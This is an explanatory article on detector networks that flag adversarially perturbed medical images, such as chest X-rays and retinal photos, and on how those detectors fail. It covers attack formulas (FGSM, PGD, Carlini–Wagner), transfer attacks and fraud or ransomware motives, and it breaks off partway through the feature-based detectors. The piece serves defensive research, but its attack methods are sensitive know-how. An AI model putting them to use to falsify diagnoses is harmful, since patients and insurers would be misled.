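# Detector networks that flag adversarial images before a medical imaging model acts on them, and how they fail

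## Adversarial images in medicine and where a detector sits

Hospitals use image classifiers, most of them deep neural networks, to help find disease in chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, pictures of moles and many other images. A classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each of a few diagnoses. Someone who knows enough about one of these networks can compute a change to the pixels, too faint for a person to notice, that makes it return a wrong diagnosis with high confidence. The altered image is called an adversarial image. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in three clinical domains in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018).

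Engineers can respond by training a classifier that is harder to fool or by filtering images before they reach the classifier. They can also leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector subnetwork (or detector), a small network that outputs the probability that an image is adversarial. The detector can warn that a diagnosis may be unreliable, but it does not correct the diagnosis.

### One chest X-ray, from scanner to report

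A radiographer takes a chest X-ray. The machine saves it in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and sends it over the hospital network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the archive from which radiologists open scans. An AI product usually gets its copy from the hospital's own systems too. In NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot*, hospital trusts send images to a shared platform, which forwards each one to the product that suits the body part and type of scan, and the product sends back its interpretation. The product shrinks the X-ray to the size the classifier takes, often 224 × 224 pixels in research, rescales the pixel values, and runs the classifier. The result either appears beside the scan when a radiologist writes the report or moves the scan up or down the reading queue.

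An attacker can tamper with scans at several points along this route. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways into a PACS, which are over the internet, over the hospital's Wi-Fi, and through physical access to the equipment. An intruder at one scanner can reach that machine's images, an intruder at a workstation can reach one doctor's cases, and an intruder at the archive can reach all the scans.

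The natural place for a detector is inside the AI product, after the image has been resized and before anyone acts on the result. The pixel values at that point are the ones the classifier uses, even if the image was altered earlier. The detector can take those pixels directly, or it can take values from the classifier's inner layers, which requires running the classifier first. Either way, the product produces two outputs for one X-ray, such as "pneumothorax 3%, adversarial 96%".

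After a flag like that, the system should withhold the classifier's result and send the scan to a radiologist, as it would if there were no AI product. Someone should also compare the flagged copy with the one in the archive. The comparison exposes tampering between the archive and the classifier, but not tampering before the scan reached the archive. Digital signatures applied when the scanner creates the file would cover more of the route.

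### How an attacker computes the change

Write the image as a list of pixel values $x$, each between 0 and 1, with correct label $y$, and write $h(x)$ for the label the classifier assigns. In the form that Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, mainly use, an altered image $x_{adv}$ is adversarial if

$$h(x_{adv}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x_{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

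The second condition is that no pixel differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. An 8-bit greyscale image has 256 levels, so a budget of 1/255 allows each pixel to change by at most one level.

Two more terms come up constantly. The classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits, $z_k$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

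$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Deep features are the numbers that the layers before the last one compute. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, put a layer of 128 units just before the output of their classifiers, so that layer turns each scan into 128 numbers.

When developers train a network, they measure its error with a loss function $\ell$, compute how the loss changes with each weight, and nudge the weights to bring it down. An attacker reuses the machinery the other way round: keep the weights fixed, compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and nudge the pixels to push it up. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of full size:

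$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(h(x), y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ has one entry per pixel. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

It may seem odd that one grey level per pixel could matter. A linear model shows why it can. Suppose the model scores a 224 × 224 greyscale X-ray for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) by multiplying each of the 50,176 pixel values by a weight and adding everything up, plus a constant. Let every weight be +0.01 or −0.01, and let one particular scan score −1.0, which the logistic function converts to a 27% probability of pneumothorax. The attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel adds only about 0.00004 to the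 score, but all the additions point the same way:

$$50{,}176 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 1.97 .$$

The score goes from −1.0 to +0.97 and the probability from 27% to 72%. If the attacker had raised or lowered each pixel at random, most of the contributions would have cancelled, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.009. The attack instead chooses each change to push the score the same way, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels.

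Real networks are not linear, but Dong and colleagues' survey credits Goodfellow and co-workers with the view that networks behave linearly enough, in spaces with this many dimensions, for the same arithmetic to apply. Ilyas and co-workers, whom the survey also covers, attribute the problem to the data. They argue that images contain faint patterns that really help to predict the label, that networks learn to use these patterns, and that an attacker can rewrite them without changing anything a person would notice. The two accounts seem compatible.

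Because a network is not linear, the best direction changes as the image changes, and one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{t-1} + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(h(x^{t-1}), y)\big)\Big).$$

It starts from the original image plus random noise within the budget. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of $\epsilon/10$ each, which could move a pixel by up to $2\epsilon$, so the projection is needed to keep the image within the budget.

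The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small FGSM steps, starting from the unaltered image. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) replaces the loss with the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the wrong classes, and keeps altering the image until the wrong class leads by a margin the attacker chooses.

### How easily medical classifiers fail

Ma and colleagues trained three classifiers. One detected diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer from retinal (fundus) photographs, one distinguished chest X-rays showing pneumothorax from those with no finding, and one classified skin images as malignant or benign. All three were ResNet-50 networks that the team had pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The team attacked the classifiers with full access to their weights and a perturbation budget of 1/255.

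| | Clean accuracy | Clean AUC | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus | 91.0% | 81.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.0% | 61.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 78.7% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

BIM and CW did about as well as PGD. The 0.4% left on the skin images appears to be two of the 467 that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

In the chest X-ray row, the drop in accuracy from 94% to zero overstates how much diagnostic skill the attack destroyed. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random pneumothorax image higher than a random normal one, was only 61%, where 50% is chance. Its 94% accuracy partly reflects class imbalance, since a classifier that labels nearly every image normal will be right most of the time on a set that is mostly normal. The fundus model was much better before the attack and fell just as far.

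Smaller budgets were nearly as effective. At 0.3/255, PGD left the chest X-ray model with 0.6% accuracy, and versions with three and four diagnoses did worse still, at 0.3% and 0.1%. As a practical threat this is less alarming than it sounds. A change of 0.3/255 is under a third of one grey level, and saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round it away. (Many medical files use finer grey scales and would keep more of it.)

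Ma and colleagues think medical classifiers are more fragile than others, but their comparison probably overstates the gap. They point out that attacks on everyday photographs often need perturbations larger than 8/255. That figure comes from targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong label out of many. Their own attacks could succeed with any wrong label, which is easier.

They offer two explanations for the fragility, one of which is texture. Maps of which pixels most affect the output show large sensitive regions in some medical images, and the team suggest that rich biological texture leads the network to focus on areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They call this a partial answer because many everyday photographs are textured too.

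Ma and colleagues favour the explanation that the networks are too big for the task. ResNet-50 was designed to classify everyday photographs, and the patterns it learns on medical images look simple by comparison. When they plotted the loss around individual images, it rose very steeply near the medical ones and stayed fairly flat near the everyday ones. They inferred that excess size causes this steepness, but every medical classifier in the study was a ResNet-50, and they didn't try a smaller network. They also found that simple detectors picked out the attacked medical images almost perfectly, which is a large part of the case for building detectors.

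### Who would attack, and whether anyone has

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, gives the fullest account of why someone would attack a medical model. It starts with financial motives. American insurers process billions of claims a year, increasingly with machine learning, and some providers already adjust their billing codes to get more claims paid. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a classifier labels it melanoma. A dishonest clinic might at first submit a picture of someone else's mole. Once the insurer checks that the picture belongs to the patient, the clinic could perturb the real one instead. In their demonstration, perturbing an image took a classifier from more than 99% confident that a mole was benign to 100% confident that it was malignant.

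If a regulator accepted an algorithm's reading of scans before and after treatment as a measure of a drug's success, a company could manipulate the trial by perturbing the "after" scans. The article also gives a hypothetical example not driven by greed, in which a doctor games an insurer's algorithm for text and billing codes to get a patient a drug she is sure the patient needs. Levy and colleagues add sabotage, patients who want to jump the queue, and a form of ransomware in which criminals alter an unknown number of scans and demand payment to reverse the changes.

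Many of the people on this list are insiders. A clinic that perturbs its own image doesn't need to break into a network, and access controls would accept the file it submits as genuine. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) make the same point about fraud from within the healthcare system in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*.

All of these schemes also need a setting where the classifier's output affects decisions on its own, because a perturbation aimed at the software achieves little if a radiologist reads every scan carefully. Such settings exist, and the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first autonomous diagnostic AI system for marketing in 2018. If a person does read the image, a forger can use a wholly AI-generated one instead. In a study that The Straits Times described in March 2026 in *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*,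 only 41% of radiologists who did not know the study's purpose spontaneously spotted the AI-generated X-rays. These are not adversarial images in the sense used here, and there is no particular reason to expect a detector trained on faint perturbations to flag them.

The *Science* article said in 2019 that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care, and as of October 2026 there is still no verified case. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on chest X-ray software at an English hospital trust, with 340 to 400 altered images over about six weeks, but it should not count as a documented case. The page is unsigned and names neither the trust nor the vendor, and no confirmation from the NHS, the regulators or the press has come to light. Its details also fit together badly, since the perturbation supposedly produced confident negative results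 but was noticed because of a cluster of middling scores.

Adversarial attacks on medical images are well demonstrated in the laboratory but have not been observed in the clinic, and it is hard to say how reassuring that is. Break-ins at imaging departments are common enough that Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) calls the departments particularly vulnerable targets, so lack of access is not what prevents attacks. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, note that radiologists may be unable to see the perturbations, and a hospital that does not check for them would have little chance of noticing. On the other hand, criminals already inside a hospital network can make money by simpler means.

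### What the attacker knows

A detector adds a second network to the system, and how much the attacker knows about the detector matters a great deal. Most studies assume one of three levels of knowledge.

In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker is unaware of the detector and targets only the classifier. The attack can still be white-box, with access to all the classifier's weights. Ma and colleagues tested this combination. In a detection paper's results table, "white-box" may therefore refer only to the classifier. Levy and colleagues complain that the medical defences published before their own work all assumed an attacker who ignores the defence.

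An attacker with full knowledge has the weights of both the classifier and the detector and can compute a perturbation that fools both at once, which is called an adaptive attack. An attacker could plausibly get this access. Levy and colleagues point out that the classifier is usually part of a commercial product, which an attacker can buy and take apart, and the attacker could presumably extract a detector shipped in the same product too.

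An intermediate attacker knows roughly how the developers built and trained the system but doesn't know its weights. In a transfer attack, this attacker trains substitutes for the classifier and the detector, computes the perturbation on the substitutes, and then tries it on the real system, where it may not work.

### When attacks transfer between medical classifiers

Bortsova and colleagues measured how often this works against classifiers without detectors. They used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, and two standard architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. The attacker could not send test queries to the target. The perturbation budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.55/255 in the units used above. They chose it as the largest change that still looked subtle on all three kinds of image. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over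 FGSM and PGD; a lower AUC means a more successful attack.

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained target, no attack | 94% | 78% | 87% |
| Both pre-trained, same architecture, same data | 0% | 31% | 61% |
| Both pre-trained, different architecture, same data | 24% | 50% | 75% |
| Target trained from scratch, no attack | 86% | 75% | 87% |
| Both from scratch, same architecture, same data | 44% | 48% | 41% |
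| Both from scratch, same architecture, separate data | 56% | 56% | 67% |
| Both from scratch, different architecture, separate data | 66% | 65% | 74% |

As a control, they randomly shuffled the computed perturbations across the pixels, keeping their size, and the AUC barely changed in the runs at this budget. As in the linear example, the same amount of change in a random direction has almost no effect.

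Shared pre-training on ImageNet made the largest difference for the retinal and chest images. When both networks had started from ImageNet weights, attacks transferred well even between different architectures. Bortsova and colleagues suspect that pre-trained networks keep some of the features they learned from photographs, which keeps their decision boundaries close together. As evidence, they note that transfer rose most where pre-training had improved accuracy most. For lymph node images, pre-training did not improve accuracy, and it weakened transfer. This pattern rests on only three applications.

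Training the target and the attacker's substitute on separate data also protected the target, even when both sets came from the same source. The protection looked strongest for small models trained from scratch on a tenth of the data, which the attacks barely affected, but on retinal images such a model had a clean AUC of only 61%, so it had little performance to lose. A pre-trained retinal model trained on the same small dataset fell from 88% to 13% under attack, even though the attacker's substitute, which had the same architecture, was trained on entirely different patients.

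Bortsova and colleagues conclude that medical systems "may not be very easy to attack" without inside access, because perturbations became visible before they became highly effective. However, that experiment used only networks trained from scratch. Most developers of medical classifiers start from ImageNet weights, so the second row of the first block is more relevant to them. The researchers advise developers to depart from standard components and public datasets where accuracy allows, and to keep the architecture and training data confidential while publishing how they tested the system.

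## Building and training a detector subnetwork

Keeping a classifier's design confidential makes attacks harder to compute, but it gives nobody a warning when one succeeds. Many of the detectors built to give that warning vary a procedure that Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) set out in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They worked at Bosch and had semi-autonomous machines in mind, but nothing in the steps depends on what the images show:

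1. Train the classifier on ordinary images in the usual way.
2. Run one attack against it on every training image, so that each image gets one adversarial copy.
3. Label the originals 0 and the copies 1.
4. Freeze the classifier, so that its weights no longer change.
5. Attach a small convolutional network to one of the classifier's inner layers and train only this network to tell the two labels apart.

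On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten categories, this turned 45,000 training images into 90,000. In use, an image passes through the classifier once. The detector branches off partway, takes the feature maps at that point (grids of features, one per filter) as input, and outputs $p_{adv}$, the probability that the image is adversarial.

Making one adversarial copy of each image keeps the two labels balanced, so the detector can't score well by labeling every image clean. Freezing the classifier's weights keeps its diagnoses the same when the detector is attached. It also keeps the training set valid, because the attack computed the adversarial copies against those weights.

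### The loss for two images

Write $t$ for the label, 0 or 1. The detector's cross-entropy loss on one image is

$$\ell_{det} = -\big[\,t\,\ln p_{adv} + (1-t)\,\ln(1-p_{adv})\,\big],$$

and training lowers the average over all the images. Only one of the two terms is ever active, since the other is multiplied by zero.

Suppose a half-trained detector gives a clean chest X-ray $p_{adv} = 0.10$ and gives its adversarial copy 0.30. The losses are

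$$-\ln(1-0.10) \approx 0.105 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\ln(0.30) \approx 1.204,$$

with an average of 0.655. Most of that comes from the copy, which the detector would pass as clean at a cut-off of 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to the detector's raw score is $p_{adv} - t$, which is +0.10 for the original and −0.70 for the copy, so the copy pulls seven times as hard on that score. If more training brings the copy up to 0.80 and leaves the original at 0.10, the average falls to 0.164.

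A detector that outputs 0.5 for every image has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. In some training runs the loss stays close to this value, which means the detector has learned nothing.

### Where to attach the detector

Metzen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer residual network with 91.3% accuracy on clean test images. They tried the detector at several depths, and it worked best against FGSM and the basic iterative method when placed after the first of the network's three groups of residual blocks. The feature maps there are more abstract than pixels but still have the full 32 × 32 resolution.

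DeepFool, by contrast, was easiest to detect at the last position, just before the classifier's final layers. This attack repeatedly estimates where the nearest class boundary lies, steps towards it, and stops as soon as the label changes. Metzen and colleagues give no reason for the result, but a plausible one is that DeepFool leaves an image barely across a boundary, which is easier to detect from layers close to the decision. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that attacks that make very slight changes tend to leave the classifier with low confidence in its wrong answer.

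The advice to attach the detector at full resolution doesn't carry over to the networks that medical developers use. ResNet-50 shrinks a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 before its first residual block. When Metzen and colleagues moved to larger photographs and a different classifier, VGG16, they attached the detector after the fourth pooling layer, where the maps of a 224 × 224 image measure only 14 × 14. They chose this position based on preliminary experiments. Anyone building a detector for a new classifier should also test several positions, training a detector at each of four or five depths and comparing them on validation images. This takes fairly little compute when the classifier is frozen.

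### What the 2017 detectors achieved

Metzen and colleagues measured accuracy on a test set made up half of clean images and half of adversarial copies, so guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, they limited most attacks either to a change of 1 to 4 levels out of 255 per pixel or to a total change of comparable size. The detectors scored above 80% against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% against every attack that reduced it below 10%. FGSM was the least effective attack at fooling the classifier while avoiding detection, and DeepFool was among the most effective.

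These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. A detector with 90% accuracy on a balanced set can have a false positive rate as high as 20%. The test also paired every clean image with an attacked copy, whether or not the attack had worked, whereas Chen and colleagues, for example, kept only copies from successful attacks.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got less encouraging results when they trained the same kind of detector at the same position on CIFAR-10. It recognised FGSM images 99% of the time, but they found training "very difficult and highly sensitive", even after trying different optimisers, settings and initial weights. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, which was not adapted to evade the detector, their best detector caught 81% of adversarial images but also flagged 28% of clean ones.

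For larger images, Metzen and colleagues used ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 10,000 training images and 500 test images. They trained the detector for 500 passes through the data instead of 20. Its accuracy was at least 85% against every attack except one, a version of the basic iterative method that limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation rather than the largest change to any pixel. At the smallest limit, a length of 400 on the 0–255 scale, the detector stayed at chance. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by about one level.

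They think the pattern was too subtle for the optimiser to find, so training stalled on a plateau or in a poor local optimum. There is good evidence that the images contained something to detect, since a detector they trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200 recognised the budget-400 images with 78% accuracy. They suggest that another depth, structure or optimiser setting might have worked. Given the 78% result, another remedy could be to begin training on large perturbations and then reduce them. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend starting from the weights of a detector that already recognises large-perturbation attacks, so that training converges quickly.

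While preparing *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) found that their detectors' accuracy on adversarial images was always close to either 100% or zero. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that an attack is undetectable, and developers should expect to repeat training from several random starts.

Metzen and colleagues argue that an attack could in principle choose among many different tiny perturbations for each image, and that a small network would have little to learn if those choices were inconsistent. Since their detectors did learn, they conclude that the attacks they tested choose perturbations fairly regularly. This conclusion applies only to those attacks, and the researchers propose randomised attacks to make detection harder.

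### Which attack and budget to train on

Metzen and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack and perturbation budget. A hospital can't do this because it doesn't know which attacks or budgets it will face, so the developer has to choose which ones to train on.

A detector can miss attacks with a smaller budget than those it was trained on. Gong and colleagues trained one on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03 (about 7.7/255). It recognised 99.97% of attacks at that budget and every attack at larger ones, but only 0.3% at 0.01 (about 2.6/255). Metzen and colleagues' detectors had a milder form of this weakness. Ma and colleagues needed a budget of only 1/255 to defeat their medical classifiers, so a detector trained at Gong's budget could well miss every attack of that kind.

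Training on very small perturbations can prevent a detector from learning well. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained detectors for chest CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Reducing the perturbation budget used in training helped the detectors recognise smaller attacks, until the adversarial images became so similar to the originals that the detectors no longer trained well. A sensible target is probably the smallest budget at which an attack still changes diagnoses, and the developer may have to start with a larger budget and reduce it gradually.

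FGSM takes little compute, but it is a poor choice as the only training attack. Carlini and Wagner's detector looked nearly perfect on simple attacks but mediocre on a strong one. Joel and colleagues trained on the basic iterative method, which is a reasonable minimum. Training on a mixture of attacks helps the detector catch the attacks in that mixture. Gong and colleagues' detector failed on JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a lot, when trained only on FGSM, but it scored over 99% on both after training on both. It is harder to say whether a mixture helps with attacks outside it.

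### How large the detector should be

There is little evidence on how large a detector subnetwork should be. For the ImageNet experiment, Metzen and colleagues used five convolutional layers with 196 filters each, followed by a small output stage, and they say they didn't tune this design. The layer sizes imply that the detector has about 2.3 million weights, compared with roughly 138 million in VGG16, and adds less than 2% to the arithmetic per image.

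A detector can be too simple. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, 2017) tested one of their methods on microRNA measurements that distinguish cancer patients' blood serum from that of controls. After being trained to recognise the strongest adversarial inputs, logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, still misclassified 87.2% of them, while a neural network misclassified 0.7%. Beyond some modest size, though, the detector's input seems to matter more than its number of weights, and the results from networks with several detectors support this.

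### Other designs

#### A separate network on raw pixels

Gong and colleagues train a detector network that is separate from the classifier, using the original images and their adversarial copies. They reported over 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on two collections of digits. A developer can build this kind of detector without access to the classifier's inner layers, as long as they can compute attacks for training. Joel and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 detectors the same way, but also tried simple classifiers, such as logistic regression, on deep features.

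The detector's high accuracy depended on the attack. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it and used their own attack for both training and testing. It still caught 98% of adversarial images of handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 it caught 70% at a false positive rate of 40%.

#### An extra class

Grosse and colleagues add an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself, so there is no second network to run. They train an ordinary classifier, compute adversarial examples against it, and then train a new classifier on batches that are two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial.

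On handwritten digits, the new classifier put at least 99.7% of FGSM images (at budgets of 0.2 and above) and about 84% of JSMA images in the extra class, along with 0.5% of clean images. But accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, or up to two and a half times as many errors. On the microRNA data, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 93.4%. This is a serious drawback in medicine, because the developer has replaced the diagnostic model and has to validate the new one from the beginning. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists detector subnetworks under "model modification", which describes this design much better than Metzen's. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's rebuild of this design did no better than their rebuild of Gong's detector.

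#### Detectors on several layers

*Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal, 2020) attaches four detectors to a frozen ResNet-18, one after each main stage. Each detector has the same structure as the part of the classifier after its attachment point and ends in two outputs, clean and adversarial. The detectors are trained separately, and an image is classified as adversarial if at least two of them flag it.

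The table gives the share of adversarial CIFAR-10 images that the earliest detector, the last detector and the vote caught.

| Attack | Earliest detector | Last detector | Vote of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.0% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| PGD | 69.5% | 82.4% | 85.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 65.5% | 80.1% | 85.0% |
| DeepFool | 72.1% | 87.9% | 94.2% |

The vote flagged at most 0.06% of clean images. The last detector has only about 5,000 weights, if the ResNet-18 is a standard one, while the earliest has about 11 million, but the last one did better on all four attacks. Adding the other three detectors gained 2 to 6.3 percentage points, which is useful but small for the number of weights they add.

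Sivamani and colleagues compare their 97.5% on FGSM with 84% for Metzen's method. The comparison is probably unfair because they used a perturbation budget of 0.2, which is 51 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, while Metzen's budget was at most 4 levels. They also trained and tested on the same attack at the same budget, and they left higher-resolution images for later work.

#### Two streams

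Chen and colleagues borrowed from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images, which also involves finding a faint signal under much stronger image content. Their detector adds the scores of two networks with the same structure. One takes the image as input, and the other takes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to each pixel, calculated as if the classifier's predicted label were correct. This loss is small for a confident prediction and larger for an image that an attack has only just pushed over a decision boundary. The gradient also carries information about the classifier.

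Both networks avoid average pooling in their early layers because averaging neighbouring pixels blurs away noise-like perturbations. They also have shortcut connections that carry a weak signal past layers where it would otherwise fade. On 224 × 224 ImageNet photographs, the detector reached 96.1% accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack and 91.5% against DDN, which makes especially small changes to the image.

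Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the detector to see what each contributed. Removing the image stream lowered accuracy on Carlini–Wagner images to 68.5% but hardly changed it on DDN images. Removing the gradient stream cut DDN accuracy to 76.2% but lowered Carlini–Wagner accuracy by only four points. Without the shortcuts, Carlini–Wagner accuracy fell to 66.4%. A small network given only the classifier's logits reached 60.6%, which suggests that a detector built from the classifier's outputs alone may perform poorly.

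### What each design costs

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of the field, compares detectors partly by their training time, the extra parameters to store, and the delay before they give an answer. The estimates below follow from the published designs and assume standard versions of the networks.

| Design | What needs training | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|
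| Metzen and colleagues | One small detector | Under 2% of the classifier's arithmetic (ImageNet version) |
| Gong and colleagues | One separate network | A full run of that network |
| Grosse and colleagues | The whole classifier, a second time | Almost none |
| Sivamani and colleagues | Four detectors | About one and a half times the classifier's arithmetic |
| Chen and colleagues | Two networks, trained together | One backward pass through the classifier, plus both networks |

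Few of these delays would matter for a chest X-ray that waits minutes or hours for a radiologist. The backward pass may still be difficult to run, because software that runs trained models often cannot compute gradients.

Making the adversarial copies adds computation to the training of every design. A ten-step attack on each training image takes ten forward and ten backward passes per image, about as much work as ten epochs of ordinary training. Metzen and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier for 100 epochs, so doing this once is practical. The developer has to repeat it for each attack and budget in the mixture, and again whenever the classifier is updated, because the old copies were made against the previous weights. A detector on an inner layer also needs retraining after each update because its input features have changed.

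*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to detect attacks on radiology models without training a detector. The method perturbs each image at test time and measures how far the classifier's prediction moves, which requires running the classifier more than once per scan. The paper also claims that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the method, but similar claims have often proved false.

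### Rebuilding the procedure for medical scans

Metzen and colleagues worked with small colour photographs. Joel and colleagues used greyscale scans, but they cropped each one around its centre and resized it. Building a detector for full-size X-rays or CT volumes requires several changes, and some possible mistakes make a detector look better than it is.

Classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet expect three colour channels, so developers commonly copy each greyscale image into all three. Standard attack code then perturbs each channel separately, which produces faintly coloured noise. A detector can easily learn to spot this noise, but no greyscale file can contain it. To avoid this problem, the attack has to apply the same perturbation to all three channels.

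The perturbation budget also needs converting to the scanner's scale. Many scanners record 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels, so a change of 1/255 of the full range is about 16 levels. The developer should round the adversarial copies to the same precision as the originals. If only the copies contain fractional grey levels, the detector may learn to recognise only those.

A detector can also learn to rely on black backgrounds. Carlini and Wagner found that a statistical detector that worked well on handwritten digits relied on the border pixels. These are nearly always exactly zero in the original images, and typical attacks made them slightly positive. Retinal photographs and many X-rays and CT slices also have large black areas. A detector could score almost perfectly by checking whether those pixels are still zero, and an attacker would evade it by leaving the background unchanged. Developers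 can guard against this by restricting the training attacks to the part of the image that shows the patient.

Texture should remain after these corrections. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) describes attacks on a network that detects faint objects in CT images of a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient. When an attack succeeded, certain texture features changed consistently, while most whole-image statistics stayed stable. This evidence comes from one phantom, and the study wasn't testing detectors, but it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' advice to keep early layers from smoothing the image.

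Larger inputs mainly increase computation. A 1,024 × 1,024 X-ray has about 21 times as many pixels as a 224 × 224 one, and a convolutional detector that averages its final map can process it with the same number of weights. But averaging over a larger map dilutes a perturbation confined to one small region, such as a single nodule, so the training set should include such localized attacks.

A detector needs more rebuilding to work on three-dimensional scans. If the classifier uses three-dimensional filters, a detector that reads its inner layers must use them too. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter has 27 weights per input channel, compared with 9 for a 3 × 3 filter, which would increase Metzen's ImageNet detector from 2.3 million weights to about 7 million. A 128 × 128 × 128 volume contains about as many values as 42 greyscale images of 224 × 224, and each step of the attack requires a forward and backward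 pass over the whole volume.

Running a two-dimensional detector on each slice and combining the results takes less computation, but false alarms accumulate across slices. With 100 slices and a 1% false positive rate on each, 63% of clean scans would contain at least one flagged slice if the errors were independent. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring slices look alike. The attacker can also spread the perturbation across the whole volume, which probably allows a smaller change in each slice than an attack on a single image would need.

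Finally, the developer has to divide the data by patient before making any adversarial copies. Slices from one CT scan look very similar, so if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the measured accuracy partly reflects overfitting to that patient.

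## Detection rates on medical images when the attacker ignores the detector

A detector subnetwork learns from examples what attacked images look like. Medical studies often compare it with simpler detectors that measure how unusual a scan's deep features are. Both kinds have scored close to 100% on medical images, but almost all of those scores come from non-adaptive attacks, which ignore the detector. The feature-based detectors fail when an attacker targets them as well as the imaging model.

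### Detectors that measure unusual features

Here $f(x)$ denotes the deep features of a scan $x$, such as the 128 numbers from the layer before the output in the classifiers that Ma and colleagues trained.

Kernel density measures how closely clean training images surround the scan in feature space. It uses only training images from the class $k$ that the classifier has assigned to the scan:

$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

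$X_k$ is the set of those training images, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. Ma and colleagues' printed formula lacks the minus sign, so a developer who copies it will get a score that rises as the scan moves away from the clean images.

With $\sigma = 1$ and only three training images, a clean scan at distances 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 from them has a density of about 0.67, while an attacked scan at distances 1.8, 2.0 and 2.1 has a density of about 0.02. The method assumes that clean images of a class lie close together, and that an attack moves a scan's features into a sparse region near or beyond the dense part of the wrong class. It also needs access to the training features, which for the chest X-ray classifier means 53,219 images with 128 features each, or about 6.8 million numbers.

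Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many directions the data spread out in around a scan. Let $r_i$ be the distance from the scan to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, out of $n$:

$$\widehat{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_n(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

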